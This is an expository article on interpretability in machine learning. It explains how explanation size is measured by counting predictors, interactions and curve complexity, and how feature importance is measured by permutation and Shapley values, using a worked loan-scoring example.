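# Interpretability as explaining machine learning predictions with few predictors, and how it is measured

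## What it means to explain a prediction with few predictors

Interpretability in machine learning is the degree to which a person can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. Researchers have proposed many definitions but have not agreed on one. Under one family of definitions, a model is more interpretable when a person needs fewer input variables to explain its predictions. These definitions have the advantage that a computer can calculate them. A loan officer can explain a refusal more easily by pointing to income and existing debt than by going through forty entries on the application form.

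### Predictors, predictions and black boxes

A predictor, also called a "feature" in machine learning, is an input variable of a model, such as an applicant's age or income. A prediction is the output the model computes from the predictor values of one case. It may be a number, such as next year's unemployment rate, or a class, such as "approve". A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters on past cases with known outcomes until the predictions come close to those outcomes. The trained model then computes predictions for new cases.

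In a linear regression, a person can read the effect of a predictor from its coefficient. A black box is a model whose parameters do not show how it reaches a prediction. Random forests, gradient boosting models and neural networks are black boxes.

A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts a case through a series of yes-or-no questions about its predictors (is income above 30,000? is the applicant under 25?) until the case reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. The training procedure grows each tree on a different random sample of the data and considers only a few randomly chosen predictors at each question, so that the trees differ. To classify a new case, the forest chooses the class that the most trees predict. When the output is a number, it averages the trees' predictions. A person can easily follow one tree but can hardly follow how a hundred trees produce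 a combined prediction.

Gradient boosting also combines trees, but grows them in sequence. It starts from a constant guess, such as the average outcome, and computes the error of that guess on each training case. It then fits a small tree to these errors (more exactly, to the gradient of the error measure, hence the name), adds a fraction of the tree's output to the prediction, and repeats with the new errors, often hundreds of times. The final prediction is the initial guess plus many small corrections, and the same predictor may be used in any number of them.

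A neural network passes the predictors through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The results become the inputs of the next layer. Training changes all the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Usually every predictor feeds every unit of the first layer, so no single weight gives the effect of a predictor such as income on the prediction.

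People accept black-box models because they often predict better. *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting* (Buckmann, Joseph and Robertson, 2021) forecasts changes in US unemployment one year ahead for the period 1990 to 2019. A random forest was the most accurate model tested. The root mean squared error of a linear regression was 8% larger over the whole period and 15% larger from September 2008, when the financial crisis broke. But economic policy makers have to account for their decisions in public, and a random forest gives them little explanation for its forecasts.

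### The definition and three ways to read it

Suppose a model f takes p predictors. An explanation that names only a subset S of them amounts to a simpler function g_S, which computes an output from the predictors in S alone. Let d measure how far the outputs of g_S lie from those of f, and let ε be the largest distance that the user of the explanation will accept. The quantity of interest is then

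k(ε) = the smallest |S| for which some g_S satisfies d(f, g_S) ≤ ε,

where |S| is the number of predictors in S. In words, k is the smallest number of predictors from which an explanation reproduces the output to a chosen tolerance. The number of predictors that an explanation names is its explanation size, and the closeness of its outputs to those of the model is its fidelity. Fidelity concerns the model and not the world: an explanation can reproduce to perfection a model that is wrong about every borrower.

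A good deal depends on which outputs the explanation has to reproduce, and how exactly. Take the model

f = 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 + x4·x5.

Each of the five predictors is a yes-or-no fact about a loan applicant, coded +1 or −1. Both values are equally likely, and the predictors are independent. The model approves the loan when the score f is positive. The last term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one predictor depends on the value of another. Moving x4 from −1 to +1 raises f by 2 when x5 is +1 and lowers it by 2 when x5 is −1.

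In the strictest sense, "few predictors" means that the model uses few predictors. If the predictors are independent, the number it uses equals k at zero tolerance over every possible input. The example model uses five, and all five are needed to compute f exactly for every applicant.

A looser reading allows the model many predictors as long as a few of them dominate its behaviour. Here x1 and x2 alone account for 13/15 of the variance of the score, about 87%. Someone who accepts losing 15% of the variance needs two predictors. Both readings are global, meaning that they concern the model's behaviour over a whole dataset or population of applicants.

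The remaining reading is local, meaning that it concerns a single prediction. It counts the predictors needed to settle that decision, so that it stays the same whatever values the others take. The literature calls such a set of predictors a sufficient reason. For an applicant with +1 on everything, x1 and x2 are sufficient because together they contribute 5 and the rest can subtract at most 2. A second applicant has x1 = +1, x2 = −1, x3 = −1, x4 = +1 and x5 = −1, which gives a score of −1, and the model refuses the loan. Settling this refusal takes four predictors. The one left out is x1, which dominates the model globally but here counts in the applicant's favor, so it is not part of the reason for the refusal. Across the 32 possible applicants, the number of predictors needed ranges from two to four.

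### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians were selecting small sets of predictors long before researchers tried to explain neural networks. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) gave accuracy and interpretation as two reasons for dissatisfaction with ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model. The concern about interpretation was that an analyst with many predictors would often like to find the smaller subset with the strongest effects.

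Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors. The lasso minimises the same sum but requires the absolute values of the coefficients to add up to no more than a bound t. With two predictors, the allowed pairs of coefficients form a square whose corners lie on the axes. Pairs with equal error form ellipses around the least-squares solution, and the lasso solution is where the smallest ellipse to reach the square touches it. Often that point is a corner, where one coefficient is exactly zero and its predictor drops out of the model. Ridge regression, an older method, bounds the sum of the squared coefficients instead. Its allowed region is a circle, which has no corners, so the coefficients shrink but hardly ever reach zero.

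When the predictors are uncorrelated, the lasso shrinks every coefficient toward zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. Least squares, fitted to the example model's outputs for all 32 applicants, gives the coefficients 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0. A lasso with t = 3, half their sum, reduces each nonzero coefficient by 1, which leaves 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, a two-predictor explanation. But x4 and x5 already had coefficients of zero under least squares, because a linear fit cannot represent their interaction. A selection method built for linear models therefore discards two predictors that can reverse a loan decision.

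Tibshirani tried the lasso on data from men awaiting prostate surgery, with eight possible predictors of their level of prostate-specific antigen. The lasso kept cancer volume, prostate weight, and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles, and a search for the best subset picked the same three. The support for prostate weight was weak, though. Over 200 resampled versions of the data, the central 90% of the fitted coefficients included zero for every predictor except cancer volume and seminal vesicle invasion.

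Breiman (2001) treated this instability as a general problem. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of 30, and generally many of the resulting regressions fit within 1% of the best one. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses describe the same incident differently. In the definition above, k may therefore be quite stable while the list of predictors is close to arbitrary.

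Breiman also held that simpler models are less accurate. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. In his tests, replacing a single tree with a forest cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter-recognition dataset, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes dataset, so the accuracy lost by using a simple model varies greatly with the data and is sometimes small. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, describe a stroke-risk model for patients with an irregular heartbeat that consists of seven if-then statements and achieves competitive accuracy. Other researchers derived it from the records of 12,586 patients. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards, and much of the work on explaining black boxes follows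 that order.

The idea also comes from psychology. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and concluded that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a very long list and treat those as the explanation. In one experiment he reports, by Read and Marcus-Newhall, participants read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea, and preferred a single cause, pregnancy, to three separate ones. To test whether people prefer a single cause merely because they think one event is more probable than three at once, Lombrozo made the explanation with several causes the more probable one. People still leaned towards the single cause, though less strongly once they knew how common each disease was.

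This is decent evidence that people like short explanations, but weaker support for counting predictors, because people do not select causes by the size of their contribution. Miller gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. The explosion needed both a faulty seal and oxygen in the air, but only the seal explains it, because everybody takes the oxygen for granted. A score of how much each factor contributes does not account for what the listener takes for granted. Miller also cites evidence against brevity itself. In work by Kulesza and colleagues on a song recommender, covering all the causes mattered more than being strictly correct.

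### Rival definitions

Counting predictors is one of several proposed ways to define interpretability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that the term had no agreed meaning but that papers used it in a quasi-mathematical way regardless. He distinguished several things it could mean. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. Lipton also considered whether people understand the training algorithm, for instance whether they can prove that it settles on a single solution.

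The example model is simulatable, since anyone can work out its predictions in their head. A neural network with the same five inputs and ten thousand weights is not, even though k is at most five for both. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, calls a model parsimonious if it retains few predictors and sparse if it has few non-zero parameters. The two properties coincide in a linear model, which may be why writers who learned from the lasso tend to conflate them. A neural network can have few predictors but many non-zero parameters, so the definition by few predictors captures only parsimony.

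Lipton's best-known objection is to calling linear models interpretable and neural networks not. He argued that nobody can understand a linear model with enough coefficients, and that it may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The same goes for long rule lists and deep trees. This at first seems to support counting predictors, since it makes a model's size matter more than its type. Buckmann and colleagues interpret it that way. They paraphrase the compact network as one that learns from only a few predictors, and cite the argument alongside Miller's finding about limited causes.

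Decomposability is more troublesome. An analyst can compress a hundred economic series into three composite variables, fit a linear model to them, and report k = 3, even if none of the three has an obvious economic meaning. Dropping predictors for brevity can also change the meaning of those that remain, so the reader may need the dropped predictors to interpret the rest. In Lipton's example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency, presumably because vulnerable people are more likely to get the vaccine.

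Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, answered Lipton by asking what makes simple models clear. He found four properties in linear models. Their geometrical shape is simple, a flat surface over the space of inputs. Each coefficient has a plain meaning. The contributions of the predictors add up without interactions. A given change in an input also produces the same change in the output everywhere, so anyone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all points. Decision trees have almost none of these properties. People understand a tree from the top down, by seeing how its questions divide the cases into regions, and they can't infer its behaviour in one region from its behaviour in another. Räz concluded that the two kinds of model are interpretable in different ways, and that no common mathematical property makes them both interpretable.

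Räz argued that interpretability varies along four dimensions: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how nonlinear the effect of a single predictor is, and the degree and complexity of interactions. He agreed with Lipton that large linear models are hard to understand, but attributed this to their size rather than their linearity, because every kind of model gets harder to understand as inputs are added. He denied that having several dimensions makes the concept ill-defined, but he gave up on a single score. A small tree can contain interactions among several predictors and still be easy to follow, so there is no fixed way to trade one dimension off against another. If Räz is right, k measures one component of interpretability, and a metric meant to capture more has to include interactions and nonlinearity separately.

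Other definitions put the audience first. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call a system interpretable to the extent that it can explain itself to a person "in understandable terms". The number of units in an explanation is one factor they list, along with what the units are (raw predictors, derived concepts, typical cases), whether they form a hierarchy, and how they combine. They ask how to compare a model that relies on few predictors with one that relies on few typical cases, which counting units cannot settle. Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data, where "relevant" means that it gives a particular audience insight into its problem. Sparsity is one way to do this, along with simulatability, modularity (a person can interpret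 parts of the model independently), and the design of more meaningful predictors. They recommend sparsity where the analyst believes that only a few signals drive the outcome, and they warn against interpreting a sparse set of predictors that changes when the data change slightly. The prostate example shows that a set can easily be this unstable.

### Why measurement is hard

Lipton observed that the demand for interpretability arises when a score computed from predictions and outcomes leaves out something that people care about, such as whether a hiring model is lawful. Researchers can check a model's predictions against the true outcomes in a test set, but no dataset contains the true explanations they would need to check a metric of interpretability in the same way. Two metrics that rank the same models differently may therefore both be sound measures of different things.

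Interpretability also depends on the audience. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that experts group individual facts into larger units. A clinician may think of autism and ADHD together as developmental disorders, for example, so a list of ten predictors may be three units to her and ten to the patient. Experts may also prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller one that does not. Time matters as well, since a doctor at the bedside has only moments, while a scientist may have days. Leblanc goes further and calls a judgement of interpretability an opinion, which a person can argue for but cannot compute. That is probably too strong for k, which has a definite value once someone fixes the distance and the tolerance, but it is fair for the claim that a lower k means a more interpretable model.

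The number of predictors needed, k, also depends on the tolerance, ε. In the example model, two predictors are enough if the user accepts a loss of 15% of the variance. Three are needed at 10%, and five at 5%, because x4 is useless without x5. k is therefore not very informative without ε, since a researcher can always get a short explanation by raising ε.

How much loss is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose x3 records the applicant's sex. It accounts for one fifteenth of the variance, so the two-predictor explanation leaves it out, yet changing x3 alone would reverse the decision for a quarter of applicants. A manager who wants the gist of the model loses little by ignoring x3, but a lawyer arguing a discrimination case needs an explanation that includes it. Murdoch and colleagues define descriptive accuracy as the degree to which an interpretation captures what the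 model has learned, and they note that in a fairness audit it can matter more than the model's predictive accuracy.

Without a ground truth for explanations, researchers need another way to tell whether a metric measures anything useful. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation tests the explanation with the people who will use it, on their real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with its help, and the experimenter records whether they catch more errors. This gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive. Human-grounded evaluation also involves people but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. In functionally-grounded evaluation, the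 researcher computes a formal property as a proxy for the explanation's quality, without involving people.

All metrics that count predictors belong to this last level. They are cheap and repeatable, and an algorithm can optimise them directly, unlike the judgements of a panel of doctors. But Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such metrics most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. A researcher who shows that a new method yields sparser models is assuming that someone has run such experiments.

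## Counting predictors, interactions and bends in the curve

### Counts tied to one type of model

Researchers often measure how simple a model is by counting its parts. In a linear model they count the nonzero coefficients, which the lasso reduces in number. In a decision tree they count all the nodes (questions and leaves), count only the leaves, or measure the depth, which is the largest number of questions on a path from the top of the tree to a leaf. In a set of if-then rules they count the rules or the conditions inside them. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) reports the total number of conditions, the number of rules and the average length of a rule. A set with fewer rules can take more reading if its rules are longer, as with five rules of eight conditions each compared with ten rules of two.

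Even for one type of model, there is no agreement on which count to use. In an ordered list of rules, the reader stops at the first rule that applies, so *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) suggests that the average number of conditions checked per case may be a more accurate measure than the total in the list. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) lets the complexity of a linear model grow with both the number and the magnitude of its coefficients, although the magnitude depends on units, such as whether income is recorded in dollars or thousands of dollars. *Interpretability with Accurate Small Models* (2019) points out that the size of a gradient boosting model may depend on both the depth of each tree and the number of boosting rounds. People who agree on how to measure size may still disagree about how large an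 interpretable model can be.

Comparing different types of model is harder, because a coefficient, a leaf and a rule have no common unit. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) nevertheless reports a single "model size", which counts coefficients in linear classifiers, leaves in trees and rules in rule sets. It also compares these models with a black box, a support vector machine that classifies a new case by its similarity to selected training cases. The paper reports the number of predictors as this model's size, but acknowledges that size "does not relate to interpretability" for such a model.

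Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They compared accuracy across all the methods for a task, but compared size only within families of models. Counting parts doesn't tell us whether a forest with 20,000 nodes is simpler than a neural network with 10,000 weights. For linear models they counted coefficients, treating anything below 10⁻⁶ as zero. The lasso kept fewer coefficients than ordinary regression. A lasso that could also use squares and products of the predictors ended up with many more terms, though these were all calculated from the same predictors. For trees they counted nodes. An algorithm that searches for the best small tree, instead of choosing one question at a time, produced much smaller trees than the standard method, but they were slightly less accurate and took about a hundred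 times as long to train.

### Counting the predictors of any model

A measure that covers both forests and networks has to ignore the parts and use only the way outputs respond to inputs. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, proposed three such measures. They write the model as

f(x) = f0 + f1(x1) + … + fp(xp) + IA(x),

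where f0 is the average output, each fj is a curve showing the effect of one predictor on its own, and IA is the remainder, which contains the interactions. The number of features is how many predictors the whole sum depends on. Interaction strength measures the size of IA, and main effect complexity measures how bent the curves are.

To find the number of features, the procedure tests the predictors one at a time. For each one, it draws M cases from the data, replaces the predictor's value in each case with a different value from elsewhere in the data, and runs the model again. If the prediction changes for any of the M cases, the count goes up by one.

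The M cases may miss a predictor that only rarely affects the output. Molnar and colleagues tested for this on models for which they knew the true number of predictors used, all trained on Boston house price data. Three decision trees used 1, 2 and 4 predictors, and six linear models with a lasso penalty used between 0 and 13. They repeated each estimate 100 times. The procedure always gave the right count for the linear models, because any change in a predictor with a nonzero coefficient changes the output. For the trees, the count was off by an average of 0.280 with 10 cases, 0.020 with 50 and 0.000 with 500. A tree may split on a predictor in only one branch, so changing that predictor doesn't affect cases that follow a different branch.

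Both situations occur in the example model. The score depends on all five predictors for every applicant, so testing one applicant is enough to get the correct count of 5. But changing x4 changes the decision for only a quarter of applicants, those for whom the first three terms cancel out. If an auditor can obtain only the decisions and tests ten randomly drawn applicants, there is about a 6% chance that none of them are in that quarter, and the count then leaves out x4.

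The number of predictors also determines how much work a thorough explanation takes. Five predictors have five curves, ten pairs that may interact, and 31 combinations of any size. With 81 predictors, there are 3,240 pairs.

### Separate curves and what they miss

The other two measures need the curves fj. Partial dependence is a common way to draw them. It sets the predictor to a chosen value in every case in the data, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. If the predictors are correlated, this produces unrealistic cases. Molnar's textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* gives the example of a model that predicts house prices. To find the effect of a living area of 30 square metres, partial dependence assigns that area to every house, even those with ten rooms. The model was never trained on such houses, so its predictions for them may be arbitrary.

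Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects to avoid this. The method divides a predictor's range into short intervals. For each case in an interval, it subtracts the prediction with the predictor at the lower end from the prediction with it at the upper end, keeping the other predictors unchanged. It averages these differences within each interval, adds up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and shifts the resulting curve so that its mean is zero. Only houses with about 30 square metres of living area contribute to the curve at that point, for instance through their predicted prices at 29 and 31 square metres. Each house keeps its own number of rooms in both predictions, so the curve for living area does not include the effect of the number of rooms.

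In the example model, each predictor has two values and therefore one interval. Raising x1 from −1 to +1 adds 6 to every score, so its curve runs from −3 to +3. The curve for x2 runs from −2 to +2, and the one for x3 from −1 to +1. The effects of raising x4 cancel out across applicants, as do those of raising x5, so both curves are flat.

Interaction strength is the share of the variation in the output that the separate curves miss:

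IAS = Σ (f − f0 − f1 − … − fp)² / Σ (f − f0)²,

with both sums taken over the cases in the data. The curves of the example model add up to 3x1 + 2x2 + x3, which is off by exactly 1 for every applicant. The variance of the score is 15, so the interaction strength is 1/15, or about 0.07.

The curves reproduce the model perfectly at a value of zero and describe individual cases less well at higher values. Molnar and colleagues illustrated this with a linear regression, a support vector machine and boosted trees trained on the same 500 simulated cases. The curves for individual cases differed more from the average curve in models with stronger interactions. The predictor x4 is an extreme example, because its average curve is flat even though changing it moves every applicant's score by 2.

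The value depends somewhat on how one draws the curves. *midr* (2025) describes a method that chooses the curves that leave the smallest share of the variation unexplained. That minimum is still 1/15 in the example, where the predictors are independent, but Molnar and colleagues' figure may be higher than the minimum when predictors are correlated.

A single figure also combines interactions between two predictors with those among three or more. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) separates them for "features", which are patterns that an auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the internal activity of a neural network. The method keeps random subsets of these features and computes how much of the variation in behaviour their individual effects leave unexplained, first alone and then with the effects of pairs added. For the five predictors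 in the example model, the same calculation leaves 1/15 of the variation unexplained after the individual effects and none after the pairs are added.

### Finding the predictors that interact

Interaction strength does not identify the predictors involved. An older measure, the H-statistic, does. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, built it from partial dependence. Let Fj be the partial dependence on predictor j, and Fjk the partial dependence on j and k together, all shifted to have a mean of zero. If the two predictors do not interact, Fjk is simply Fj + Fk. The statistic measures the departure from this:

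H²jk = Σ (Fjk − Fj − Fk)² / Σ F²jk.

A companion statistic, H²j, measures whether predictor j interacts with any other predictor. It compares the full output with the sum of Fj and the partial dependence on all the other predictors together, and divides by the variation of the full output.

To test the statistics, Friedman and Popescu simulated 5,000 cases with 100 predictors, of which only eight affected the outcome. Three acted jointly, two acted as a pair, and three acted separately. Because chance alone can produce values above zero, they fitted a version of the model without interactions, generated ten artificial datasets from it by shuffling its errors, and refitted the full model to each. They then subtracted the average result from the original values. After this correction, the three joint predictors had high values, the pair had somewhat lower ones, and the three separate predictors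 showed no sign of interacting.

The baseline requires retraining the model with its interactions switched off, which is not possible for every type of model. Welchowski and Edelmann propose a hypothesis test for interactions that works with any black-box model.

In the example model, H²45 is 1 because the joint effect of x4 and x5 consists entirely of their interaction. Yet the interaction accounts for only a fifteenth of the variance of the score. Friedman and Popescu warned that an interaction can be highly significant without having much influence on the model. They suggested dividing by the variation of the full output when only influential interactions matter. Doing so gives 1/15 here.

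Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, fitted boosted trees to simulated data with one true interaction. The H-statistic ranked two other pairs of predictors highest, though none of those four predictors affected the outcome. Molnar's chapter *Feature Interaction* gives a likely reason. If two predictors hardly affect the output, the statistic's denominator is close to zero, and a tiny accidental interaction can produce a very large ratio.

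Greenwell and colleagues proposed an alternative that did identify the true pair. It measures how much one predictor's partial dependence curve varies while the other predictor is held fixed, and checks whether that amount changes when the other is fixed at a different value. But it fails on the example model. With x5 at +1, the curve for x4 rises from −1 to +1, and with x5 at −1 it falls from +1 to −1. The curve varies by the same amount in both cases, so the method detects no interaction, even though the two predictors affect the prediction only through their interaction.

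When two predictors are closely correlated, a model can represent the curved effect of one as an interaction between them, and it may predict just as well either way. Friedman and Popescu therefore distinguished interactions in the model from interactions in the world, and changed how their trees grow to favor splitting on predictors already used in the same branch.

The H-statistic is also slow to compute. For one pair of predictors, it can take 2n² runs of the model on n cases, or eight million runs for 2,000 cases. The computation needed for an accumulated local effects curve grows only in proportion to n. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) uses these curves to measure each predictor's interactions as the difference between its total effect and its effect on its own.

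### How bent the curves are

Main effect complexity measures how many numbers it takes to describe the curves. The procedure first fits a straight line to a curve. If the line explains less than 95% of the curve's variance, the procedure splits the range at the point that gives the best fit and fits a line to each part. It keeps adding breakpoints until the lines explain at least 95% or the number of segments reaches a maximum. Then it flattens every segment it can without dropping below 95%. The score is the number of nonzero intercepts and slopes that remain, minus one for the first intercept.

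A straight line and a single step between two flat levels each score 1, while a V shape scores 3. Molnar and colleagues average the scores, weighting each curve by its variance, to get one value for the whole model. In the example model, the curves for x1, x2 and x3 are straight lines and the flat ones have zero weight, so the main effect complexity is 1. Molnar and colleagues chose the 95% threshold because the fitted lines looked right to them.

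*Evaluating explainability for machine learning predictions using model-agnostic metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) measures the bends in another way and also includes several metrics that concern importance. Its explainability ease metric takes the second derivative of the partial dependence curve, the rate at which the slope changes, at a series of points and combines the absolute values into one number. A straight line gets zero by this formula, but the reported scores are reversed, with 1 as the ideal.

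The models predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease, largely from voice recordings. Linear regression scored 1.000 for explainability ease, gradient boosting 0.868 and a random forest 0.632. The forest had the lowest average error of the three. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, boosting scored 0.974 for explainability ease and the forest 0.969.

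Munoz and colleagues also grade the curves of the most important predictors as easy, medium or difficult. An easy curve keeps the same trend throughout, a medium one changes trend once, and a difficult one changes trend at least twice. On the Adult data, all the curves for logistic regression were easy. Gradient boosting had two easy curves and a medium one for age, while the forest had two easy curves and the rest were medium. An explainability ease close to 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that every curve is easy to read.

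The example model scores perfectly on main effect complexity and explainability ease because a curve through two points cannot bend. Neither measure accounts for the interaction between x4 and x5.

### The three measures on four datasets

Molnar and colleagues used their measures as targets in an automated search for models of wine quality. They also computed the measures for seven models on four datasets, which cover bike rentals (9 predictors), Boston house prices (13), superconductors (81) and abalone, a kind of shellfish (8). Each entry below gives the number of predictors used, the interaction strength and the main effect complexity, in that order.

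| Model | Bike rentals | Boston housing | Superconductors | Abalone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 9 / 0.00 / 1.5 | 13 / 0.00 / 1.0 | 81 / 0.00 / 1.0 | 8 / 0.00 / 1.0 |
| Regularised linear regression | 9 / 0.00 / 1.1 | 8 / 0.00 / 1.0 | 50 / 0.00 / 1.0 | 6 / 0.00 / 1.0 |
| Boosted additive model | 8 / 0.00 / 1.6 | 10 / 0.00 / 2.5 | 14 / 0.00 / 1.7 | 4 / 0.00 / 1.1 |
| Decision tree, depth 2 | 2 / 0.01 / 1.0 | 2 / 0.02 / 1.7 | 3 / 0.22 / 1.0 | 1 / 0.02 / 3.0 |
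| Decision tree | 6 / 0.07 / 1.1 | 4 / 0.12 / 1.9 | 8 / 0.23 / 1.0 | 3 / 0.09 / 2.8 |
| Support vector machine | 8 / 0.04 / 1.6 | 13 / 0.09 / 1.7 | 81 / 0.25 / 2.2 | 8 / 0.12 / 1.0 |
| Random forest | 9 / 0.06 / 1.8 | 13 / 0.10 / 2.5 | 81 / 0.25 / 3.0 | 8 / 0.30 / 1.7 |

The linear models and the boosted additive model, which is a sum of one-predictor curves, cannot model interactions, so their interaction strength is zero. The linear models also have a main effect complexity of 1, except on the bike data, where predictors with several categories need one level per category.

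Linear regression and the random forest both use every predictor on all four datasets, so only the other two measures distinguish them. For bike rentals, the forest's interaction strength is only 0.06, which suggests that a separate curve for each predictor describes these data well. For superconductors it is 0.25, and the forest's flexibility makes it more accurate, with a mean squared error of 167 against 337 for linear regression.

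On the abalone data, the support vector machine and the forest have the same error, 4.6, and both use all eight predictors, so counting predictors gives no reason to choose between them. Molnar and colleagues lean towards the support vector machine because its curves are straight lines and its interactions are weaker.

Short trees get oddly high scores on these measures. The depth-2 tree for abalone uses one predictor and has at most three splits, so it is easy to memorise. Yet its main effect complexity is 3.0, the highest of any model on that dataset and well above the forest's 1.7. This is because the tree's four leaves form four flat levels, and the measure counts one intercept for each level and subtracts one. For superconductors, the depth-2 tree has an interaction strength of 0.22, nearly as high as the forest's. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore whether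 a model can take the form of a tree, but that form is what makes a short tree easy to follow. This fits Räz's point that people understand trees and linear models in different ways.

The abalone tree also has an interaction strength of 0.02, although a model with one predictor cannot contain an interaction. The figure presumably comes from error in estimating the curve, so small values in the table probably mean little.

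### Where a count of predictors misleads

A predictor with a negligible effect counts as much as the strongest one. Adding 0.001·x6 to the example model would raise the number of features from 5 to 6 without changing any loan decision. In Friedman and Popescu's simulation, the fitted model had 351 terms, although only eight predictors affected the outcome. None of the 92 irrelevant predictors had more than 5% of the importance of the relevant ones, but each one that appeared in a term still adds one to the number of features. The six most important terms alone gave a reasonable picture of how the outcome depended on the eight relevant predictors.

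An analyst can ignore small effects by setting a threshold, as Billa and colleagues did for coefficients. But the count then depends on the threshold, just as k depends on the tolerance. In the example model, changing x1 moves the score by 6, changing x2 by 4, and changing any of the others by 2. Counting only predictors that move the score by more than 2 reduces the number from five to two.

The count also depends on how the data is prepared. Billa and colleagues, as many others do, turned each categorical predictor into a set of yes-or-no columns, one per category. This turns the month of an application into twelve predictors. Feature engineering, the construction of new predictors from raw ones, can have the opposite effect. Suppose the bank computes z = x4·x5 in advance and supplies it as a predictor. The model is then 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 + z, with four predictors and an interaction strength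 of zero. If the bank instead computes the entire score in advance and supplies it as a "credit rating", the model has one predictor, no interactions and a straight-line curve, the best possible result on all three of Molnar and colleagues' measures. Every applicant still receives the same decision, and one who asks for the reason learns only that the credit rating was too low.

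## How concentrated the importance is

Counting predictors gives one with a negligible effect the same weight as the strongest. Measures of concentration instead use an importance vector, which lists each predictor's share of the total contribution to the model's outputs. The shares are non-negative and add up to one. If a few predictors hold most of the total, an explanation that names only those few covers most of the model's behaviour. Analysts can calculate the shares in several ways and can also choose how to summarise them as one number, and both choices affect the result.

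### Importance by shuffling

Permutation importance is the increase in a model's error when an analyst shuffles one predictor's values among the cases, destroying the information in that predictor. Holistic AI's *Explainability*, a guide to the company's software, describes the procedure. The analyst computes the model's error on a dataset, shuffles one column, and computes the error again. The analyst then restores the column, repeats the procedure for each remaining predictor, and divides each increase by the sum of all the increases to get shares. The method works for any model and requires no retraining.

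If the recorded outcome in the example model, f = 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 + x4·x5, is the score itself, the error is zero before any shuffling. Shuffling x1 gives half of the applicants the opposite value, which moves their scores by 6, so the mean squared error rises to 18. It rises to 8 for x2 and to 2 for each of the other three. The shares of the total increase are therefore 0.563 for x1, 0.25 for x2 and 0.063 for each of the others. The interaction counts in full for both x4 and x5, because shuffling either one destroys it.

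The shares depend on which error the analyst measures. If the error is the proportion of wrong loan decisions, shuffling x1 makes 37.5% of decisions wrong, and shuffling any other predictor makes 12.5% wrong. The shares become 0.429 for x1 and 0.143 for each of the others, so x2 is no longer more important than x3.

Holistic AI's guide also allows the analyst to divide the error after shuffling by the original error instead of subtracting. An unused predictor then has an importance of 1 rather than 0 and takes a share of the total, which makes any model look less concentrated. Munoz and colleagues note that there is also no consensus on whether to shuffle the training data or data the model has not seen.

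### Importance by Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the predictors. The analyst first chooses a function v(S) that gives the value of knowing only the predictors in a set S. The Shapley value of predictor i is

φi = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and p is the number of predictors. This amounts to revealing the predictors one at a time in every possible order and averaging what predictor i adds when its turn comes.

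For a global importance vector, v(S) can be the output variance that the predictors in S account for. In the example model, x1 always adds 9, x2 always adds 4 and x3 always adds 1. Revealing x4 adds 1 if x5 is already known and nothing otherwise. x5 comes before x4 in half of the orders, so x4 gets 0.5, and so does x5. Dividing by the total variance of 15 gives shares of 0.600, 0.267, 0.067, 0.033 and 0.033. Unlike permutation, this method counts the interaction once and splits it equally between x4 and x5.

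Shapley values can also explain a single prediction. v(S) is then the average output over all applicants who share this applicant's values for the predictors in S. For an applicant with x1 = +1, knowing x1 raises the expected score by 3. Twenty predictors form more than a million sets. SHAP, a widely used method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values without going through every set. The values may be negative, so researchers usually take their absolute values before turning them into shares. For every applicant in the example, the absolute values are 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the shares are 0.429, 0.286, 0.143, 0.071 and 0.071.

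### Reducing the vector to one number

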